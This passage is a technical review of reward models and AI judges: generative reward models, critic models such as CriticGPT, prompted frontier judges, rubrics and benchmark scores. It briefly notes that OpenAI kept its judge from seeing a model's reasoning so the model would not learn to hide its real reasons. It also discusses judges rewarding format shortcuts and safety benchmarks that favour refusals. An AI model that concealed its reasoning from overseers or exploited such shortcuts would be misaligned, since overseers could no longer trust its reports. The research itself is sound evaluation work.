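- DeepSeek-GRM uses a method called self-principled critique tuning. For each question the model writes its own principles, then a critique of each reply, then scores. In the first stage, the developers sample many judgments and fine-tune on the correct ones, leaving out questions the model always gets right. In the second, the model earns 1 when the labelled best reply gets the top score and loses 1 otherwise.
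- RM-R1 first decides whether it is looking at a chat request or a reasoning problem. For chat it writes a rubric and applies it. For a reasoning problem it works out its own answer before it compares the replies. Training starts with distillation from stronger models and continues with GRPO, which rewards only the correctness of the verdict.
- JudgeLRM gives both replies a score and earns separate rewards for correct formatting, for ranking the right reply higher and for scores close to the reference.
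- J1, from Meta, trains on about 22,000 pairs that the developers generated themselves from chat requests and mathematics problems. It sees each pair in both orders and can earn credit for getting both right, which discourages position bias.

In all of these systems, the reward depends mainly or only on the verdict. Poor reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict gets the same reward as good reasoning, and with two options a guess is right half the time. The criteria that DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write for themselves are also rewarded for leading to the labelled verdict. If the label on the benefit question favours reply A, training will reward principles about leaving decisions to the user over principles about honesty towards the public. Training therefore selects principles for agreeing with the labels, so they are not the independent standard they appear to be.

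### How much the training gained

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for many of these systems. The table shows some of them, in percent. Both benchmarks have mostly clear answers.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Prompted judge | 86.7 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 88.2 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion parameters | Scalar, 2024 | 94.3 | 70.0 |
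| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | Scalar, 2025 | 93.7 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | Generative | 88.5 | 72.7 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion, better version | Generative | 90.9 | 83.9 |
| J1, 8 billion | Generative | 85.7 | 73.4 |
| J1, 70 billion | Generative | 93.3 | 82.7 |

Scalar models lead on RewardBench, but Wu and colleagues point out that in its mathematics items the preferred answer often has its result in a box and the rejected answer does not, so a model can score well by learning the format. This shortcut works less well on RM-Bench, where the best generative models scored well above the scalar models of 2024. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, then closed most of the gap, but it needed about 20 million labelled pairs. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter generative model on 20,000 pairs, and it reached 88.2% on RM-Bench when it always reasoned. The clearest advantage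 of reasoning may therefore be that it lets a model learn more from a small dataset.

The lead is over prompted judges from 2024, which their developers have since replaced, so it may not hold against newer models. Reported scores for the same model also vary between papers. GPT-4o scores 72.5% on RM-Bench in Wu and colleagues' table and 68.8% in the *Think-J* paper.

Comparing models built from the same base is more informative. When Huang and colleagues prompted Qwen-2.5-32B, it scored 86.5% on RewardBench and 68.3% on RM-Bench. After Think-J training on 9,832 examples, it scored 90.5% and 79.8%. They also trained scalar models from smaller bases on the same preference data. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, Think-J scored 85.3% on RewardBench and the scalar model scored 77.3%. Starting from Llama 3 8B, the scores were nearly equal, at 84.1% for Think-J and 83.9% for the scalar model. These gaps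 slightly overstate Think-J's advantage, since the team reported whichever of its two training versions did better. The team also claimed the best result on every benchmark, although CompassJudger, an earlier fine-tuned judge, scored 80.7% on one of them and Think-J scored 75.8%.

### Reasoning only on uncertain cases

Reward models take far longer to write a judgment than to compute a score. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took about 0.12 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds to give a reasoned one. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions with checkable answers, reasoning corrected a wrong immediate verdict in 25.7% of cases but changed a right one to a wrong one in 18.1%.

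Fast-Slow Thinking RM is one model with two modes. Training first uses the Bradley-Terry loss to teach it to name the better reply in its first token, then uses GRPO to teach it to reason whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt. Without the first stage, the 4-billion-parameter version often failed to reach a verdict on JudgeBench and scored 55.1%, compared with 69.4% with both stages.

In use, the model always gives the quick verdict first, and software checks two measures of confidence. One is the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B", which is only 0.15 if they are 0.55 and 0.40. The other is how much probability goes to tokens that are not verdicts. If both measures fall below thresholds taken from the training data, the software adds "tie" and the model reasons, reusing its earlier computation on the prompt. The table compares this with reasoning on every case.

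| Benchmark | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning when unsure | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% |

The savings shrink as the questions get harder, but an average case still took about 19 seconds instead of 26. Of the 5,687 cases the model settled immediately, it got 214 wrong, and reasoning would have fixed 64 of those. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that confident mistakes bypass the check. This could matter more for value-laden questions than one would expect from these numbers. A judge trained on labels that favor replies such as A will be confident about the benefit question, so it will skip the reasoning that might have shown a user which standard it applied.

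Xue and colleagues' system, E-GRM, measures uncertainty by producing five short answers in parallel and checking whether at least four agree. If they do, it stops. Otherwise it writes several longer chains of reasoning, and the trained scoring model picks the best. The short answers were enough for 58% of the mathematics problems. The team claims to have cut response time by 62% and computation by 49%, but its own ablation table shows savings of only 39% and 34% against a basic system that always reasons (2.2 seconds instead of 3.6, and 15.7 trillion operations instead of 23.7). The 49% seems to be how much computation rose when the team removed the trigger for longer reasoning. On RM-Bench, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 79.2%, about the same as the 79.1% that Wu and colleagues list for the RM-R1 version built on the same kind of model.

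Agreement between repeated answers is a better signal for mathematics than for choosing between two replies, because five wrong answers to a mathematics problem will usually differ. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses at random will give the same verdict at least four times out of five in 37.5% of cases, and a biased judge will nearly always agree with itself.

### Good rankings that make poor rewards

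Developers want reward models mainly for training other models, where the advantage of generative models has been hard to use. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same 40,500 human-labelled examples. The generative model was clearly more accurate at picking the better of two replies. They then used each model's scores as rewards in GRPO and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which reports how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of an older GPT-4. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, the win rate was 30.5% after training with the scalar model and 31.4% after training with the generative one.

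They trace the problem to the verdict-token probability. Once a judge has written a paragraph explaining why a reply is good, its verdict is already decided. In a generative model that judged single replies, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9, leaving only 11.7% in between. Such scores provide little more than a pass-or-fail judgment.

GRPO needs more than that, because it scales each reward by the mean and standard deviation of its group:

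advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If five of eight replies get 0.99 and three get 0.01, the five all receive an advantage of about 0.77 and the three about −1.29, even if one of the five is excellent and the others are just passable. If all eight replies score between 0.97 and 0.99, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns meaningless differences into large ones. The probability also measures the judge's confidence rather than the size of the difference in quality, since a judge can be certain that one reply is very slightly better.

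Dropping the reasoning is meant to give smoother probabilities, but it loses the judge's main strength and changed little in Wang and colleagues' tests. With the 8-billion-parameter reward model, it lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.8% to 35.1% and slightly raised the scores on the other four benchmarks. They propose Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC), which keeps the reasoning and computes rewards from the verdicts alone. In the first version, the judge compares every pair of replies in the group, and each reply earns 0.1 per win. With eight replies, this takes 28 comparisons and gives rewards from 0 to 0.7.

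Verdicts can contradict one another, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. To settle this, the judge votes several times on each pair, and the algorithm looks for the order that overrules the fewest votes. If A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2 and C beats A by 5 to 3, it drops the weakest result and ranks them A, B, C. The second version compares each reply with a fixed set of anchors, written beforehand by a reference model, and counts how many anchors the reply beats.

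The table shows results with reward models of 8 billion parameters, for a trained model that reasons before it replies.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Verdict-token probability | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins against the rest of the group | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
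| Wins against anchors, with eight votes each | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

Extra computation does not explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many calls to the 3-billion-parameter judge as the ranking method used, its win rate was 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4% for ranking within the group. More votes and more anchors helped, with diminishing returns. The anchor method needs fewer comparisons than ranking the group only when there are few anchors. With the eight replies and eight anchors of the main experiments, it needs 64, more than twice as many as ranking, although its reported training time was shorter. Another prompted judge determined the win rate, so it measures that judge's preferences. Liu and colleagues ran a controlled study of whether reasoning judges hold up under longer training.

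Rewards from ranking within the group only partly reflect how much better one reply is than another, although Wang and colleagues argue that their rewards do reflect this. When eight replies are ranked, their rewards are always 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, whether the replies are nearly identical or very different. Anchors avoid this because all eight replies can beat the same anchors. Majority votes also hide the size of a preference on contested questions. A 5-to-3 vote for cautious advice counts as the same win as an 8-to-0 vote, so a slight leaning in the judge can become a strong and steady signal to the trained model.

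Lee and colleagues' LatentRM returns to a scalar score but has the scalar model read written reasoning first. A generator writes criteria, an evaluation of each reply and a mark out of ten. A copy of the model with a scalar head reads this text and produces a separate scalar score for each reply. Training rewards the generator for reasoning that leads the scalar model to the human ranking, whether or not the written marks are right. LatentRM reached 82.8% on RM-Bench and 72.1% on PPE Correctness, better than the plain scalar and generative models in the same study. The team also trained a chat model with each reward model. The one trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model, but only 51.5% against the one trained with the generative model.

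Safety was again the exception. On safety prompts like those in the training data, the plain scalar model's rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.929 with the reference, compared with 0.850 for LatentRM and 0.758 for the generative model. Lee and colleagues suspect that LatentRM neglected safety because mathematics and general chat made up 70% of the training data. It may also be that reasoning helps less when a label records a convention about what is acceptable, because a judge can learn such a convention from examples but cannot derive it by reasoning.

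## Critic models that point out flaws

A critic model returns a list of claimed faults, and a person or another model can check each one. With a scoring judge, the only way to check the verdict is to judge the replies again. Checking a claimed fault is usually easier than finding it. A programmer may need an hour to discover that a function fails on an empty list, but can confirm it in a minute once someone has pointed it out.

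A critic can miss real faults or invent false ones. If a reply has four faults and the critic lists five, three of them real, its recall (the share of real faults it finds) is 3/4 and its precision (the share of its claims that are true) is 3/5. A longer list tends to raise recall and lower precision. Researchers also count nitpicks, which are true but too trivial to matter.

### From summaries to planted bugs

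OpenAI developed the idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), training models on human-written critiques of short summaries. In one example, a summary of a passage about a quiet king called Steve placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. On deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 50% more often.

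The team also compared how well models could detect that an answer was flawed with how well they could name the flaw. Naming lagged behind detection and showed no clear sign of catching up as models grew. When a critic reports no flaw, that is therefore only weak evidence that it detected none.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the method to code with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. CriticGPT reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. For most of the training data, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to plant subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in review. The team asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to spot.

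The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques with the description of the planted bug, and rated each on whether it caught that bug, missed other serious problems, and contained nitpicks or invented bugs. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and the critic was trained with reinforcement learning to score well on that model.

Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the critiques were of ordinary code that had received low ratings. They agreed much more when the code contained a planted bug and they could read its description, which gave them something definite to compare the critiques against. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse.

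The trained critic CriticGPT and a prompted ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the humans' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a prompted ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

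That test favours CriticGPT, which was trained on the same kind of bugs. A fairer test uses bugs that ChatGPT made on its own and that a rater had already noticed. On these, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers and to those of the prompted ChatGPT, 63% of the time in each comparison. But a critic trained with reinforcement learning alone could be less thorough than the prompted model on these bugs, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors seldom planted.

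### Trading thoroughness against invented faults

To make critiques longer without filling them with false claims, the team added a search at the time of use, called Force Sampling Beam Search. The software makes the critic begin a quotation from the answer, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces a further quotation from each, and samples four more continuations of both. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The software picks the one with the highest value of

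reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

If a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4, a bonus of 0.1 per comment puts the shorter critique ahead, 1.2 to 0.9. Raising the bonus to 0.3 puts the longer one ahead, 1.9 to 1.6. By changing the bonus, a developer can get more thorough or more cautious critiques without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection.

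In another test, human reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. Raters preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone, so the teams had no advantage over the model in overall preference.

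Critics can miss bugs that tests catch. On very hard competition problems, an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly help contractors tell a program that passed its tests from one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run the programs. The team had needed many samples to find these pairs, and suspects that a single critique used too little computation to find the bugs.

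### CriticGPT outside code

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, so they were outside the critic's training. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time.

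This is direct evidence that a critic trained on code finds faults outside code, but the gap between 24% and 6% overstates the gain. The first figure appears to be a share of the answers that the critic flagged, and the second is a share of all re-rated answers. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the whole set, no more than plain re-rating found. Reviewers may also have lowered some ratings because a critique was persuasive. The experiment did not include a prompted critic, so it is unclear how much of the ability came from training on code and how much GPT-4 already had. The paper also does not break down the faults by type, and many could have been factual errors.

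### Writing a critique before a score

Some reward models write a critique of a reply before scoring it. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) first taught a model to critique replies, using examples written by the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The model then wrote its own critiques of the training replies. Finally, the team added a scalar head that reads the prompt, the reply and the critique, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss. On RewardBench, the method beat ordinary scalar models by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 with 70 billion.

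Training the head on the model's own critiques turned out to be essential, because those are the critiques it reads in use. In a test where a model wrote 16 replies and the reward model picked one, training the head on the larger model's critiques instead lowered the win rate of the chosen replies by 3.31 points at 8 billion parameters. That is more than the 1.84 points that critiques had gained over the ordinary scalar model. Llama 3.1 405B also labelled the training preferences and judged these wins, so the win rates partly measure how well the reward models learned its preferences.

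This training does not require the score to follow from the critique, because the head can also respond directly to the reply. Judges that write a critique and then a verdict have a similar problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with the reasons people had given for the same preferences, and counted a critique as flawed if its main points did not match the human ones closely enough. Among verdicts that matched the human label, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. Some of these critiques may have given a different but defensible reason. On mathematics problems, by contrast, a right answer almost never came with invalid reasoning.

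The order of critique and verdict also affects how often the two agree. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two judges whether medical and scientific answers met rubric criteria. According to another model that audited the judges' output, the critique supported the verdict more often in seven of eight settings when the verdict came first. The team suggests that an inaccurate critique can mislead a weak judge if it comes first. But a critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that the critique gives the reasons behind the verdict.

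### Critics trained by reinforcement learning since 2025

Newer critics need fewer human ratings of critiques. *Critique-RL* (2025) rewards a critic both for telling good answers from bad ones and for giving feedback that helps improve them. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic identifies the criterion that a reply is most likely to fail, and an external checker tests the reply against it. The experiments covered factual text and code, where such checks are possible.

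Creative writing has no such checker. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained critics with 7 to 9 billion parameters to comment on short stories. Three small reward models, trained on 1,920 human-rated comments, score whether feedback addresses the story's biggest problem, is specific to the story, and would improve the story if followed. They trained the critics with GRPO, using the average of the three scores as the reward. Five people with writing or editing experience rated the resulting feedback from 1 to 5.

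| Critic | Addresses the biggest problem | Following it would help | Constructive overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B), prompted | 4.23 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma 2, trained on all three scores | 4.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma 2, trained only on whether following it would help | 4.45 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Training helped, but the untrained Gemma had already beaten Gemini, so the win over Gemini is not mainly due to training. The raters agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31. None of the three scores directly penalises an invented fault. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that only 2.8% of their critic's feedback got the lowest overall rating. They also warn that the critic learns its annotators' shared taste, which may conflict with an author's aims.

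Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for creative writing and research reports. A judge rewarded critiques that named a real weakness and led another model to fix it. On a writing benchmark, first drafts scored 72.33. Revision raised the score to 73.30 without a critique, 73.82 with critiques from a prompted gpt-oss-120B, and 75.11 with critiques from the trained critic. The much larger prompted critic was barely more useful than a request for a second draft. The trained critic had an advantage because it had learned what this particular reviser could act on.

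It is unknown whether a trained critic still beats a prompted frontier model. CriticGPT beat the ChatGPT of 2024, and the two writing studies used Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120B as their prompted critics, neither a frontier model in 2026. Researchers use newer frontier models to check critiques. For example, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues compared their reward judge's scores with those of Claude Opus 4.8. But a model that is good at checking critiques may not be equally good at finding faults.

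### What a claim about values can be checked against

OpenAI chose code partly because it is easier to tell whether a problem in code is real, since a reviewer can run the program on the input that is supposed to break it. There is no such test for whether reply B, which tells the user to report the friend today, is paternalistic. But that charge combines several claims, so part of it can still be checked.

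| Claim about reply B | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| It never suggests talking to the friend | The text of the reply |
| It treats all paid work as fraud, though this benefit allows some | The rules of the benefit |
| It fails to leave the decision with the user, as the rubric requires | The rubric and the text |
| A counsellor would object to it | Critiques by counsellors |
| The user's freedom to decide matters more here than public money | Only a standard that someone has already accepted |

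A critic that quotes the passage it objects to, as CriticGPT does, makes the first three kinds of claim quick to check, though the third may need interpretation if the rubric is vague. Checking the third kind shows only whether the critic applied the rubric correctly, so people who reject the rubric will not accept that the passage is flawed.

For the fourth kind, researchers compare a critique with human ones. *EnGRICH* (2026) has GPT-5.5 turn the written feedback from human raters into a checklist of three to seven points, extract the claims in the critic's text, and match each claim to at most one point. The score is

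F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims and h is the number of points. With five claims, four points and three full matches, F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. The formula penalises missed and unsupported claims alike.

Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand and tested ways of checking them automatically. GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those in a human reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 73% to 92%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a second model is a poor check on a critic unless it has a human reference.

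For value-laden questions, that comparison takes the reference raters' standard as correct. In one of the paper's examples, the judge compares two messages to a friend who has lost a job. The human critique faults the cheerier message for "toxic positivity", while the judge wrote that its upbeat energy would lift the friend's spirits. The paper treats the judge's critique as missing the main flaw. Some people who have lost a job would agree with the judge, and a checklist written by them would score its critique higher.

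Planted faults have the same problem. If a contractor deleted the sentence in reply A that leaves the decision with the user, everyone would know what had changed, but whether the reply was worse would still depend on the standard. Staff at a benefits office might consider the edited reply an improvement.

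## The case for prompting a frontier model instead

People who favour prompted judges think judging well mostly takes broad knowledge, careful reading and the ability to follow instructions, which the strongest general models already have. Changing the criteria means editing the prompt, which takes minutes, while a fine-tuned judge may need new labels and more training. When a better model comes out, developers can switch to it without training it.

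Tan and colleagues found some evidence that judging draws on general ability. They had four models solve the problems in JudgeBench and judge pairs of answers to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, and Llama 3.1 405B solved 57.7% and judged 56.9% correctly. The two scores matched less closely within individual subjects. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the coding problems but judged only 59.5% of the coding pairs correctly, so a model that can do a task may still be poor at judging attempts at it.

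Newer models usually judge better. *OSReward* (2026) gave 27 judges the same prompt, which asked whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, GPT-5.5 came second, and GPT-4o ranked far lower. But GPT-5 ranked above the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so developers still need to test a new model before they switch.

*RightDiff* (2026), which presents a generative reward model, acknowledges that prompted judges have broad world knowledge but describes them as prone to stylistic shortcuts because they follow no structured procedure. Supporters of prompting would answer that the prompt can specify one.

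### Building the judge

A judge's prompt usually sets a role, the criteria, a scale and the form of the answer. One template in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tells the model that it is a strict, expert judge and has it score one reply on one criterion, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The model must write its reasoning before the score. *HIPO* (2026) also scores criteria separately, with one prompt for whether a reply obeys the system's instructions and another for whether it is useful to the user. Both prompts define violations and include calibration anchors, which specify what the scores mean.

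The following invented prompt applies these ideas to the question about the friend's disability benefit.

> You are reviewing advice that an assistant gave to a member of the public. Compare the two replies using only the criteria below, whatever you think the user should do.
>
> 1. The reply explains what is likely to follow from each option.
> 2. The reply leaves the decision with the user.
> 3. The reply says plainly when something is against the law.
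>
> If the criteria conflict, 1 outweighs 2, and 2 outweighs 3. Ignore length and formatting.
>
> Scale: 1 = the first reply is clearly better; 2 = the first is slightly better; 3 = the criteria do not separate them; 4 = the second is slightly better; 5 = the second is clearly better.
>
> Example: a user asks whether to tell the landlord about a neighbour's dog. The first reply sets out what could happen either way. The second says only "Tell the landlord." Score: 1.
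>
> For each criterion, quote the passage that decides it. Write the score alone on the last line.

The sentence about conflicts matters a lot because reply A does better on the first two criteria, while reply B, which says that benefit fraud is a crime, does better on the third. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgeProfile* that a rubric names criteria but leaves the judge to decide how much each one matters. A benefits office that cares most about the law could move criterion 3 to the top, though judges may not follow such changes reliably.

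The developer then runs the prompt several times with the replies in each order. Suppose that with A first, four runs give scores of 2, 2, 1 and 2, for an average of 1.75. With B first, they give 4, 3, 4 and 4. Subtracting each of these from 6 converts them to the same scale as the first four, giving 2, 3, 2 and 2, for an average of 2.25. The overall average is 2, so A is slightly better. The half-point gap between the orders suggests that this judge has a small bias towards whichever reply comes first. Averaging cancels that bias but, as with repeated votes, would not remove a bias towards cautious advice.

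A judge that picks the best of four replies at once could receive them in any of 24 orders. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) used seven fixed orders with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and combined the results into one score per reply.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured what some of these steps add on RewardBench 2, excluding its Ties domain. Both work at the company Composo AI. GPT-5.4, with reasoning off, scored each of the four replies to a prompt from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as a mistake. The added criterion was one sentence per domain, which they fixed before collecting any data.

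| GPT-5.4 as judge | Accuracy | Ties | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, one sample | 71.7% | 20.4% | 1 |
| One added criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | about 1 |
| Eight samples, averaged | 81.5% | 4.5% | 5 |
| Added criterion and eight samples | 83.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |

Breaking ties could account for most of the gain from extra samples, since ties fell by 15.9 points while accuracy rose by 9.8. Three samples gave most of the improvement. Showing the judge an already scored reply as a reference added one or two points with a single sample but almost nothing with an average of eight. The best result in the study, 85.8%, came from a smaller and cheaper model, which by elimination must be Claude Haiku 4.5.

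### Judges with a written standard

Laboratories often give a prompted judge a standard written by experts or the company. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in December 2024, that standard is the company's safety specifications. A reasoning model receives a user's request with the relevant specification and writes its reasoning and a reply. A second reasoning model, also given the specification, scores the result, and OpenAI fine-tunes the model on the high-scoring examples. The training prompts omit the specification, so the model has to learn its content.

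A judge with the specification also supplies the reward in the reinforcement learning that follows. It sees only the reply because OpenAI did not want to put direct pressure on the trained model's reasoning, which might teach the model to hide its real reasons. The method needs no human-written answers, and OpenAI can revise the specification without relabelling thousands of examples. But wherever the specification is vague, the trained model learns the judge's interpretation of it.

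HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark from May 2025, relies on doctors instead. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging replies to them. GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each criterion. OpenAI compared its decisions with physicians' own on a set of criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.71, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did in five of the benchmark's seven themes. This is good evidence that a prompted model can apply a specific medical criterion about as reliably as a doctor. It is weaker evidence that a prompted model can choose well between two replies without criteria, since the physicians had already decided what mattered.

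*Beyond Rubrics* tried something close to that harder task. Qwen3-8B wrote several replies to each HealthBench question, and judges picked the better reply from pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.1, without seeing the physicians' criteria. A written guide to judging helped greatly on other benchmarks, but here it brought a significant gain only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper attributes this to the medical knowledge the task requires and to how similar the replies were. If that is right, instructions cannot make up for missing knowledge, which is a reason to start from the strongest general model.

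Some papers validate their judges less thoroughly. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, had three legal experts grade replies to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. It chose Gemini 3 Pro as its judge because that model's scores agreed with the experts' grades better than those of GPT-5.1 or Qwen3-Max. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) justifies its use of GPT-4o as a safety judge mainly by citing earlier work in which advanced models agreed with people about 80% of the time. That figure may not hold for a different set of safety questions.

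### Whether reasoning helps

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with reasoning switched on and off. They tested every pair in the original RewardBench in both orders. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent.

| Qwen3-4B | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning problems |
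|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| No reasoning, seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 |
| No reasoning, written rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about ten points on average and took 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation. Adding seven worked examples took about eight times the computation and raised accuracy by less than half as much. Reasoning also raised the model's consistency across changes in the order of the replies from 83.4% to 91.3%.

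The exception was safety, where the rubric did best. Jayarao and colleagues explain that judging safety means applying a detailed policy. Their rubrics described a proper refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests. They say this advantage held across model sizes, but the rubric lowered the smallest model's safety accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%. The comparison also does not show how well a judge with both a rubric and reasoning would do, because it treats them as alternatives.

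These are very small models. The best evidence from larger ones is JudgeBench, where Tan and colleagues used one prompt with many models. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9% at its low, medium and high reasoning settings, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o. At the high setting it judged every coding pair correctly but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs, not far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.3% without extended reasoning. As with the generative reward models, reasoning helped most where a judge could work out the right answer. For questions that depend on values, a clear written standard may matter more, though the evidence comes from small models and a safety benchmark with fixed labels.

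### Scores on the two main benchmarks

The table below gives RewardBench 2 results, in percentages, from Malik and colleagues and *Beyond Rubrics*. The averages cover the five domains other than Ties.

| Judge | Kind | Average | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Scalar | 84.7 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted, 2025 | 79.2 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted, 2025 | 75.0 | 89.5 |
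| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Prompted, 2026 | 68.3 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a written guide | Prompted, 2026 | 86.8 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 57.0 | 69.6 |
| Rubric-ARM, 8 billion | Generative | 60.8 | 42.7 |
| RRM, 32 billion | Generative | 60.2 | 55.1 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion | Generative | 47.3 | 44.4 |

The set-ups differ, so small gaps mean little. Malik and colleagues, for example, tried two ways of prompting each language model and reported the better result. Still, the generative reward models did badly, and on safety all three were well behind a small prompted model. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters beat every prompted model that had no guide. GPT-5.4 came close to the scalar model, with 83.6%, when given an added criterion and eight samples, though Lail and Markham calculated accuracy over all items rather than averaging the domains.

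The DeepSeek model itself produced the written guide behind its jump. It judged 100 labelled cases in a domain, and a copy of it read those judgments with the right answers and drafted several procedures for judging. The software kept the procedures that did best on the same 100 cases, added principles to them and chose the best final version. This is a form of training on the benchmark's labels, though it changes the guide's text instead of the model's weights. A guide for one domain can also lower accuracy in another. The guide for Focus, the domain with off-topic replies, lowered accuracy on factuality by 21 points.

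The safety gain, from 68.0% to 96.4%, may show little more than that the judge has learned the benchmark's convention. Each safety item in RewardBench 2 has one correct reply, which declines the request, and three incorrect replies that comply. A guide based on 100 such cases can simply teach the judge to prefer refusals. Lail and Markham's safety criterion also favors refusals, since it has the judge focus on whether a reply appropriately refuses harmful requests.

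Without labelled cases, models wrote less helpful guidance. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own rubric for each question, its average fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. When DeepSeek wrote its own rubrics, its average barely changed, but its safety score fell to 60.9%. The rubrics' most common fault was leaving out important criteria, probably because the model wrote them before seeing the replies. Guides also helped trained judges. Rubric-ARM's judge reached 75.4% with a guide, compared with 70.5% for Qwen3-8B with a guide.

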